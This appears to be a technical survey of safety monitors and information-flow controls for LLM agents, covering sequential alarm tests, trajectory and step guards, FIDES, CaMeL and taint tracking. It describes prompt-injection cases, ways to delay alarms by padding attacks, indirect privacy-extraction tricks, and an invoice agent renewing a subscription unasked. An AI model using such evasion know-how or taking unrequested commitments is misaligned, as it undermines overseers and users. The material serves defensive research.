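$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

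The ratio covers the whole sequence of scores, so the steps don't have to be independent. This matters because ten suspicious scores caused by the same odd email are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

In successful runs, this ratio averages 1 at every step, because weighting $p_{\text{bad}}/p_{\text{good}}$ by $p_{\text{good}}$ leaves $p_{\text{bad}}$, which sums to 1. The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The chance that such a gambler ever reaches 50 dollars is at most 1 in 50, however long the game lasts. Similarly, an alarm level of $1/\alpha$ keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most $\alpha$.

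In practice the two distributions are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a simple classifier for each step, trained on labelled runs. They then set the alarm level from a separate set of successful runs, recording the highest value of $M_t$ in each run and choosing a level that few of these values exceed. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, they need at least 59 runs in this set, or 299 for a limit of 1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that a calibrated level can detect more than the strict level of $1/\alpha$, but an unlucky calibration set can push the false alarm rate above the limit.

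A safety version could set its alarm level using only harmless runs, which are easy to collect. It would need harmful runs only to learn the ratio, and a poorly learned ratio would cause missed harm, not extra false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues report that, across six datasets and three agents, their method detected more and controlled false alarms better than simpler thresholds. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

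The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it puts no limit on missed harm. An attacker might also delay the alarm by padding an attack with ordinary work, because the ratio can fall. After nine suspicious steps have raised it to 38.4, two steps that are each twice as likely in good runs bring it down to 9.6.

### False alarms over a long run

A guard that judges every step separately has the opposite problem, because its errors accumulate. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another. In a harmless run of 200 steps, the chance of at least one alarm is

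$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The guard correctly passes 99 of every 100 harmless steps, yet its benign firing rate is 87%. To lower that rate to 1%, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless step in 20,000. Errors in real runs probably cluster, for example because the guard misclassifies the same tool every time, and clustering would lower the 87% somewhat. Estimating how often a guard will interrupt people still requires knowing how long the runs are, as well as the error rate per step.

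### Guards that judge the whole run

Predicates and step scores require someone to decide in advance what to measure, while learned guards read the run itself. AgentDoG, the only guard in the earlier comparison on TraceSafe and ATBench that was built for whole runs, labels a complete trajectory safe or unsafe. According to Jiao and Anderson, its developers generated more than 100,000 synthetic runs and kept about half for training. ATBench comes from the same generator, so AgentDoG's score there is probably inflated.

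Jiao and Anderson's own detector, TACIT, from September 2026, never asks a model for a verdict. It feeds the finished trajectory to an unmodified language model, takes the numbers that represent the text at one of the model's middle layers, and applies logistic regression to them:

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + c)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector from the middle layer, $\mathbf{u}$ and $c$ are learned from labelled runs, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The simplest version has about 5,000 trained parameters. It returns a verdict in 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which has to generate its answer as text.

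This design follows from the earlier experiment with paired runs that were identical except for a gap in a tool description. The guards' verdicts missed the difference, but a simple linear readout of their middle layers ranked the unsafe run higher in up to 94% of pairs, and in up to 98% inside general-purpose models. When Jiao and Anderson made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, the readout fell to near chance, as it should. The guards therefore seem to hold information about the problem internally that does not reach their verdicts.

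TACIT reads the internal states of its own model, not the agent's, so it works with closed agents but can't detect a plan that the agent never wrote down. A harness could run it after every step, since it needs only one pass over the text. But Jiao and Anderson tested it only on complete trajectories, so its accuracy on unfinished runs is unknown.

### Guards that judge each step

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard to judge a tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, all earlier steps and the pending call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in the data, and whether the call is safe, unsafe or doubtful. During training, it lost a third of its reward for each wrong judgment.

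They compared two ways of using these verdicts with GPT-4o as the agent. LlamaFirewall, an existing guardrail system, ends the run when its guard raises an alarm. Their own system, TS-Flow, returns TS-Guard's analysis to the agent so that it can choose another action. On AgentDojo, with prompt injections present, the results were:

| Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
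| None | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| End the run (LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard) | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| Return feedback (TS-Flow with TS-Guard) | 1.16% | 42.78% |

Returning feedback stopped almost as many attacks and doubled the number of completed tasks, which fits the difference between stopping and alerting in ProbGuard's household test. The content of the feedback also matters. With another agent model, 7.0% of the indirect injections in ASB succeeded when the agent received TS-Guard's full analysis, compared with 26.0% when it received only the safety rating. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may ignore the feedback, which would be a serious weakness if an injection had already taken control of the agent.

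In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) focus on a common mistake of such guards, flagging a harmless action because something else in the run looks dangerous. For example, an agent may read a malicious email, recognise it, and continue with the user's task. To teach the guard the difference, they generated groups of runs that are identical up to a risky step. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it notices the risk and finds a safe alternative. Each group also includes an ordinary task with the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as a sign of danger. During training, they gave extra weight to either safe or unsafe cases, depending on which the guard was getting wrong more often.

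StepGuard reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn by 77.3% on average, while task completion fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, where the user is malicious, it reduced the agent's score for harmful tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of the other guards tested on AgentHarm achieved a good balance between blocking harmful tasks and allowing harmless ones either.

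Zheng and colleagues also compared guards on both kinds of judgement:

| Guard | Accuracy on whole runs | Accuracy on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |

AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe actions but correctly passed only 26.5% of safe ones, so as a checkpoint it would block nearly three in four harmless actions. It was built to label whole runs, so this isn't a fair measure of it. One unsafe step makes a whole run unsafe, and a guard that has learned this may also flag the safe actions in that run. TS-Guard did much better, passing 94.4% of safe actions. But if its errors were independent, it would still raise at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless 20-action runs.

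### Early verdicts and late ones

Mou and colleagues argue that guards for finished trajectories can't intervene in time. That is clearly true of harm within the run being judged, but a late verdict has advantages. Suppose an agent copies a customer database to a temporary folder. The copy looks the same whether the agent is about to make a backup or send the data to a stranger, and only the next steps show which. A guard that waits until the end can take those steps into account. It also gives one verdict per run, so its false alarms don't accumulate across steps. But the data may be gone by the end of the run, and the verdict is then useful mainly for repairing damage and improving the rules.

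TS-Guard and StepGuard judge each step using everything up to the pending call, but they can't use what happens after it. This matters little in the database example, because the guard can allow the copy and block the upload. It matters more when the first damaging step looks harmless given everything known so far. Even with a better model, no guard can reliably block that step without also blocking harmless runs that look the same up to that point.

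A compromise is to judge the trajectory repeatedly as it grows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that controls on individual actions were not enough during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, so the company paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In a replay of a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low-severity. It did not publish detection or false-alarm rates.

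With repeated verdicts, false alarms accumulate again. A natural remedy would be to feed a step guard's scores into a sequential test, which limits false alarms over a whole run and can work with scores from any guard.

### Where the estimates break down

ProbGuard's main weakness is the choice of abstract states. In the four-state example, a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are both "briefly away", so both get a 75% chance of staying safe. Splitting the state by elapsed time would fix this, but every extra predicate can double the number of states, and each state needs enough recorded visits to give reliable frequencies. By the paper's analysis, estimating the probabilities for the cars to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs. For the household tasks, a stronger form of the guarantee would take between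 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30 runs. More runs wouldn't help if the predicates leave out something important, because the guarantee covers errors in the frequencies, not the choice of states.

New tasks are a problem for all of these methods. ProbGuard learned its chains from runs of the same tasks and scenarios that it then monitored, so it has no estimate for a request nobody has recorded. TACIT's scores dropped on other unfamiliar benchmarks as well as TraceSafe. Across six benchmarks, its best version averaged 86.2 macro-F1 after training on examples from all of them, but 65.7 when the researchers left the tested benchmark out of training. AgentDoG scored 61.1 on the same runs, so most of TACIT's large lead came from familiarity with the benchmarks. StepGuard did better in a narrower test. After training on two of ATBench's eight sources of risk, it judged the other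 six with 74.9% accuracy, nearly as well as a version trained on all eight (76.8%). But all eight sources share one benchmark's style, so generalising across them is easier than generalising to a new set of tools.

Changing the agent's model can also invalidate an estimate. ProbGuard's transition frequencies describe how GPT-4o mini behaved in the recorded runs, and the system doesn't update them during use. A newer model might leave the kitchen less often or turn off the stove first. Even an alert changes the agent's behaviour, so the chain no longer describes a run accurately after the first intervention. The sequential test's limit on false alarms similarly depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set the alarm level. An operator would have to recalibrate with new labelled runs after each model update.

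Guards that read text depend less on one agent's behavior. Jiao and Anderson tested TACIT on runs by five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and it beat the best existing guard by more than 24 points. When they left that benchmark out of the training data, however, TACIT's best version led AgentDoG by only 8 points.

Long runs cause additional difficulties. In a run of 200 steps, a guard that rereads the history before every call processes 20,100 steps' worth of text, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. The sequential test needs a classifier for each step number, and there may be too few long recorded runs to train the classifiers for late steps. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and a guard built on a language model could plausibly have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues say their tests of StepGuard don't cover longer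 workflows.

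## Labelling data and controlling where it flows

An attacker who controls part of what a guard reads can try to fool it. Information-flow control avoids this by tracking where data came from instead of judging its content. It works like taint tracking, but uses labels instead of a single mark. An integrity label records how much to trust the data, and a confidentiality label records who may see it.

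### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form. Her model has a set of labels, an operation $\oplus$ that combines them, and a relation $\rightarrow$ that defines the permitted flows. If a program computes a value from inputs with labels $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and stores it in a place with label $B$, the model permits this only if

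$$A_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus A_n \rightarrow B$$

The combined label on the left is the join, the least restrictive label that still covers every input. For example, a report based on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

Denning derives the rules for these labels from the need for consistency. If data may flow from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, the model must also permit the flow from $A$ to $C$, because a program could copy the data in two steps. If two values may each flow to $C$, so may their combination, because a program could copy both there and then combine them. A finite set of labels that meets these conditions and includes a least restrictive label forms a lattice.

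If every operation respects the rule, so does any sequence of operations. This is the most useful consequence for agents, because checking actions one at a time can then enforce a policy about the whole run, as long as the labels record the relevant history.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies the model to agents. Tools that read data are the sources, and tools that act are the sinks. A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. An integrity label can be the set of people who could have written the data, and the join of two such labels includes everyone in either set. Often it is enough to label data as public or secret, and as trusted or untrusted.

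### One run in four steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up what the company owes Acme, read Acme's latest email and pay the bill. The agent's context is everything the model has read so far, and its label is the join of the labels of its parts.

| Step | What the agent does | Label of the new item | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the user's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
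| 2 | Reads the company's ledger | Trusted, secret | Trusted, secret |
| 3 | Reads Acme's email | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, secret |
| 4 | Proposes a payment | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |

The proposed payment takes the label of the whole context, because the enforcement system can't determine which part of the context led the model to propose it. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The payment violates the first policy, so the system refuses it.

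It would refuse the payment even if Acme's email were harmless and the agent had taken the account number and amount from the ledger. The join never becomes less restrictive, so the system also refuses every later payment, deletion or other consequential call in the run. If the agent had paid the bill before opening the email, the system would have allowed the payment.

This is over-tainting, where marks spread to data that the marked source did not affect, so the system blocks harmless actions. Operating systems had the same problem long before LLMs. Denning describes ADEPT-50, which labelled each running process with the join of the labels of all the files it had opened. The permanent "fence" that Dongol analysed is similar but uses a single switch instead of a lattice.

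Over-tainting reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Costa and colleagues enforced policies like these on an ordinary agent with one label for its whole context. With no attack present, it completed 42% of AgentDojo tasks, averaged over the benchmark's four environments, compared with 84% without the policies. Most newer designs try to recover some of that loss by labelling smaller units.

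### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is coarser still, because it restricts a whole session and doesn't track data at all. It allows an agent at most two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

If a task requires all three, the agent needs human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar list of properties that are dangerous together.

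An email assistant normally has all three. Its developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, run it without any private data, or require a person to check drafts addressed to anyone outside a trusted list. Meta also allows some changes to this combination during a session, so an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

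The rule's main attraction is simplicity. A developer can apply it to a design on paper, without labelling data or changing the harness. But the agent loses a capability, or needs a person's attention, even for actions that no untrusted text could have influenced. Meta acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them, and that approval doesn't suit agents that work in the background. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, or false information that an injection puts into its answers.

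### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, labels individual messages and variables. It is designed to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to Alice on Slack. FIDES handles this as follows:

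1. The planning model asks for the emails. FIDES stores their text and returns a name such as `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planning model passes that name to a second, quarantined LLM with an instruction to summarise. This LLM reads the emails but has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with Alice as the recipient and the name of the second variable as the message. FIDES checks the labels and inserts the text.

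The message is untrusted, but the planning model decided to send it and chose the recipient without reading the emails, so those decisions are trusted. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message. An injected instruction could still make the summary empty or misleading, but it couldn't change who receives it.

The planning model can also open a variable and read it. The model's context then takes on the variable's label, which puts the agent in the same position as the one that read Acme's email.

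### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of this kind can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secret parts, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means that the public parts are equal. Applying the same calls to either version must leave the same public data behind.

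The definition holds the calls fixed, so it does not cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls. Noninterference would also cover this, but Costa and colleagues, like Dongol, consider it too restrictive.

Denning discusses a short program by Fenton that shows how hard these indirect flows are to track during a run. In Python it would look like this:

```
b = c = False
if not a: c = True
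if not c: b = True
```

Here `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start as public. Suppose the tracker marks a variable as secret whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret value. If `a` is true, the program skips the first assignment, so `c` stays false and public, and the program then sets `b` to true. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, and the program skips the second assignment. In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a`, but its label is public. The tracker misses the leak because it labels variables only when an assignment runs, and skipping the assignment to `c` also reveals the value of `a`. An agent could leak a secret the same way by not making a call.

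The guarantee also requires the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions to be trustworthy, and its proof treats the model as deterministic. Most importantly, the labels must be correct. If a tool labels text from a stranger as trusted, FIDES will treat it as trusted from then on.

### How well FIDES worked

In AgentDojo, 152 prompt injections succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without policy checks. Costa and colleagues counted these by hand after removing cases the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES allowed none with policy checks and 21 without them, about as many as a simple filter that removes unneeded tools (20).

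However, none succeeded against the ordinary agent with policy checks either. The checks provide the security, and hiding data in variables is a way to complete more tasks under them:

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
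| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In tests without attacks, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same kind of checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1 model. With GPT-4o, it completed only about 50% of tasks in these tests, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3% with o1, but the policy checks were turned off, so that figure measures how much the variables reduce task completion, not how much enforcing the policies does.

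FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. The ordinary agent also lost nothing on these tasks, because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably mishandle variables less often.

The perfect security score is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Their labels therefore covered every place where the benchmark's attackers could write, but nobody deploying a real agent has a list of all the places where attackers could write.

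Labels are little guide to the quality of a decision, as one banking task shows. The user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid each transaction's untrusted description and showed the amounts and dates, which it had labelled trusted. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at any description. This broke no policy, because the context was still trusted.

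### CaMeL

In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, the planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of such a program, slightly shortened here:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
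send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second line calls a quarantined LLM, which reads the messages but has no tools. An injection in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the model that wrote the program never reads the channel. But the injection could make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data passed to them.

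CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches two labels to every value. One lists the sources the value came from, and the other lists who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. In the example, the address came from the channel through the quarantined LLM, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message.

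Labels on single values could also separate the two banking runs that Kekatos and colleagues compared, if the agent's tools label the bank's records as trusted and emails as untrusted. But the amount in the legitimate run may come from the supplier's emailed invoice. One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount is tainted, so it would then block the legitimate payment too. A policy that checked only the recipient would allow the payment, but it would also let an attacker who hacked the supplier's mailbox inflate the bill.

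CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change the program or get past a policy that checks for it. The text can still determine which branch of an `if` runs when the condition depends on it. The guarantee assumes that the user's request, the system prompts and the outputs of certain tools are trustworthy, that the policies cover the dangerous cases, and that the interpreter tracks labels correctly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents, where each agent treats content injected through its tools as untrusted data.

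According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt injections with comparable task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues got a less favourable result for task performance in 2026, when they ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. By their count, CaMeL completed 49 tasks, blocked 26, and ran a program that didn't do what the user wanted in the other 22. They did not run the same model without CaMeL, so some of the loss may be due to the model. A better planner would probably fix many of the 22 faulty programs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* likewise predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models improve at planning and coding. A better planner may not help with the 26 blocked tasks, since some may need an action that the policies forbid.

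### CaMeLoT

CaMeL has the complete program before anything runs, so another program can analyse it first. Denning proposed checking ordinary programs this way, partly because stopping a program during a run can itself leak information. For example, if someone can read the record of violations, a malicious program could reveal a secret number by deliberately causing that many violations.

CaMeLoT, from September 2026, adds such a check to CaMeL. It converts the program into a finite-state machine and records at each state which tool the program calls, which tools it has already called and which arguments are tainted. A model checker then examines every path through the machine for violations of rules written in temporal logic. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the offending path and rewrites the program.

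One rule for an agent in a security team requires that someone resolves or escalates every ticket the agent opens:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{create ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve} \lor \text{escalate}))$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". A monitor that only allows or blocks calls during a run cannot enforce an $\mathbf{AF}$ requirement, such as Ray's rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. CaMeLoT can, because the program shows every path the run could take. However, it establishes only that the program calls the right tool, not that the call succeeds.

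Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this agent and, for each rule, an unsafe program that violates it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected because they chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, and it doesn't show how often real agents would break such rules. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the program in 59 of 75 tasks, after excluding another 22 where the programs didn't do what the user wanted.

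Checking in advance makes over-tainting worse in some respects. The description of a calendar event is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but CaMeLoT can't identify the author before the program runs, so it marks the description as tainted. It also marks everything the quarantined LLM returns, even if the input was only the user's own words. A false alarm does less harm at this stage, because no tool has run yet and the planning model often has to rewrite the program only once. CaMeLoT doesn't track who may read a value, and leaves those checks to CaMeL.

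### Which designs are in use

Meta, Microsoft and Google have published little evidence that these designs are in use. Meta explains the Rule of Two with hypothetical agents, including a travel assistant and an internal coding agent, and names no product that follows it. Microsoft's researchers have released code and a tutorial for FIDES, and Google's research code for CaMeL is public. Developers can therefore try both, but these releases don't show that either company uses its design in a product.

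OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies that deploy agents that untrusted context should be able to influence an agent but not authorise a consequential action on its own. This principle is close to the first policy of Costa and colleagues. The guide does not describe OpenAI's own products.

The guide also includes a case that labels would not catch. An agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are both permitted and there is no prompt injection, but the agent has made a commitment that nobody asked it to make.

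### Who may relax a label

Joining labels never makes them less restrictive, so a system that only joins them would eventually block most useful work. Systems therefore allow deliberate exceptions to the flow rule. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, and declassification releases secret data. A system's security depends on who can make these exceptions.

The user is the obvious person to declassify or endorse data. Someone who asks an agent to send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer has in effect declassified it for that lawyer. Costa and colleagues note that a system could allow any release of secret data if no untrusted data has influenced the call, because such a release is probably intentional. An injected email would then be unable to trigger one. In the supplier example, the user could endorse the amount on the invoice by confirming it. This works only if the confirmation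 request shows where the amount came from and the user reads it.

A policy's author can also grant exceptions in advance. In FIDES, the planning model can limit what untrusted text can express by requiring the quarantined LLM to answer yes or no or to choose from a fixed list. FIDES adds the type of each answer to its label. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but reject free text, since a yes or no can hardly contain an injected instruction.

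A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but FIDES does not add up the bits across answers. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so ten answers have the same label as one, even though together they can distinguish 1,024 cases. A single bit can also do harm, for example if the question is whether an invoice is genuine. Costa and colleagues left this mechanism out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well it works.

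Software can grant exceptions too. Costa and colleagues mention running a document through a prompt-injection classifier and upgrading its label if the classifier finds nothing. They warn that this could weaken the guarantee. If the classifier misses an injection, every later check will treat the document as trusted. The worst choice would be to let the planning model endorse text it has just read, since an attacker could write a request for endorsement into it.

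### Privacy leaks without an injection

Declassification is especially difficult when an agent has to share some private information and withhold the rest. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) examines outsiders who try to extract private data from a personal agent through ordinary requests.

In one example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. Under a strong existing defence, the agent must verify identity and obtain consent whenever it receives a request for information. Rather than ask for the diagnosis, Emily creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes and asks Jane to contribute. The agent treats this as collaboration, so it writes the diagnosis into the page without starting the consent procedure.

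Another attack gives the agent a mixture of real and invented records to clean up. The agent refuses to delete the real ones, which reveals them even though it writes out no private information. A third attack sends the request through one channel and collects the answer in another, so that the agent doesn't connect them. These attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items despite the consent procedure, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks the procedure was built to withstand.

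Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, labels private records by their owner and checks every call that writes or shares data. The check runs even if the agent misunderstands the task. When it takes judgement to tell whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, FlowSeal gives the output and the record to a separate LLM that never sees the conversation. Across eight attacks, at most 3.3% of private items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best competing defence. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the record-cleaning attack leaked nothing under FlowSeal, compared with 34.7% under PrivacyChecker, an existing defence.

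The record-cleaning result is interesting because explicit secrecy doesn't rule out leaks through what an agent chooses not to do. But the final decision to release data still depends on a language model. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection, the main threat that FIDES and CaMeL address, from their threat model, so FlowSeal would complement those systems more than replace them.

### When the next step depends on untrusted text

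In many tasks, untrusted data only passes through the agent. The same calls summarise three emails and send the summary to Alice, whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls and one final answer would solve it for every possible state $d$ of the stored data:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \text{solutions}(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Hiding data in variables works well for these tasks because the planning model doesn't need to know what the variables contain. It fails when no single sequence of tool calls works for every state. For example, a user might ask the agent to read the newest emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The right calls then depend on text that a stranger may have written.

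FIDES can handle this case in stages. The quarantined LLM first checks whether there is a meeting request, and the planning model receives only a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined LLM extracts the details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool. The policy has to make exceptions for the untrusted answer in the planning model's context and the untrusted details in the event. An attacker could therefore create an event with a false time or add participants, but could not make the agent do anything else. That risk seems acceptable for a calendar, but much less so for a payment.

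In some tasks, the agent can't plan even this much because its next step depends on the data it reads. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks requires the agent to read a file and update the user's information as the file instructs. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES blocks the update, and Costa and colleagues consider this the intended result. They classify 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% of the Slack and banking tasks as data-dependent in this way, or 20 of the benchmark's 97 tasks.

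A developer could list the permitted actions in advance and let the quarantined LLM choose among them, but this works only if the developer anticipated what the file would require. Otherwise, someone has to endorse the file. If the user wrote it, the system could label it as trusted from the start. If a supplier or customer wrote it, the agent can carry out the file's instructions only if the user reads and approves them, or if the system gives that outsider some authority over the user's account.

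## Tracing influence through the language model

When an agent has to read untrusted text, a label-based system treats everything the model writes afterwards as affected by that text, which is often wrong. A monitor that could trace which inputs influenced a tool call would block fewer harmless calls and could identify the email or web page behind a harmful one.

### Why taint tracking breaks at the model

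A taint tracker for ordinary software relies on the program's instructions. If a program runs `c = a + b`, the tracker marks `c` when `a` or `b` is marked and ignores every other variable. A language model has no such instructions for a tracker to read. It computes each word from all the text in its context, and nothing in that computation cleanly separates the inputs that mattered from the ones that didn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through a model an open problem. According to the paper, a system can only assume for now that the output carries every label of the input.

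Copying is the easiest flow to trace. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send a backup to `backup@attacker.io`, and the agent's next email goes to that address. A tracker can find the same address in the web page and the email.

A model can also paraphrase. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a research agent that reads a web page containing a hidden request to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its memo. The memo describes the patient's cancer and treatment in new wording, so a search for copied sentences finds nothing.

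Influence on a choice is even harder to trace. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page, then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page determines who gets the email, but both names came from the user, and the email need not contain anything from the page. Anyone who controls the page can therefore choose between them without leaving any text to match.

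### Marking everything or only what matches

A system can catch all of these flows by marking everything a model writes after reading untrusted text, but it will also mark output that the text did not influence. Costa and colleagues call this approach sound but possibly too conservative. Marking only outputs that match the source text lets ordinary work continue, but misses the reworded memo and the choice of recipient.

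A designer could track content and ignore influence on choices. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, this would mean dropping one term from one rule. The paper warns that the resulting guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Language models fit this description well, since the same sentence can be information in one context and an instruction in another.

Costa and colleagues point to a better compromise by Siddiqui et al., who estimate which messages influenced a response, then have the model rewrite it using only those messages. The new response is about as useful as the old one but needs fewer labels. The labels stay largely reliable even if the estimate is wrong, because the model can't draw directly on messages left out of the rewrite. Those messages can still influence the new response indirectly, since the choice of which messages to keep depended on all of them.

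*GIF* (2026) measures how strongly each passage influences the output by perturbing the numbers that represent the passage inside the model and measuring how much the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. A policy can then ignore passages that have little effect, but a small flow can still be decisive, as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually give.

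### NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, audits runs after they finish. The operator lists the sources, such as web search, and the sinks, such as email. NeuroTaint records how text moved from tool results through later steps, including through stored memory. For each call to a sink, it then looks for evidence that a source contributed:

1. It adds a random code to the source text when the agent retrieves it, then checks whether the code appears in the call.
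2. It looks for wording that the source and the call share.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and compares them.
4. It repeats this comparison with short chunks of the source, because one injected sentence barely changes the vector for a long page.
5. If it has found nothing so far, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text.

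The fifth step is meant to detect influence on a choice. In their published prompt, Cai and colleagues ask a model to predict what the agent would do, although one of their examples describes running the agent again. A prediction is weaker evidence than a rerun, and the model assigns the confidence score to its own prediction.

Their main example of such influence could also be traced with a plain text search. A poisoned search result tells the agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent does so. Cai and colleagues say attacks of this kind leave no data footprint in the call, but the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the call.

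TaintBench's developers knew of no existing benchmark that labelled whether a source had influenced a sink, so they built one with 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 flows (6.5%) and raised false alarms on 16 of the 200 scenarios without a flow (8%). It detected 37 of the 40 cases where a source influenced a choice. Seven of the 13 misses were in scenarios where the agent had reworded the text over several steps.

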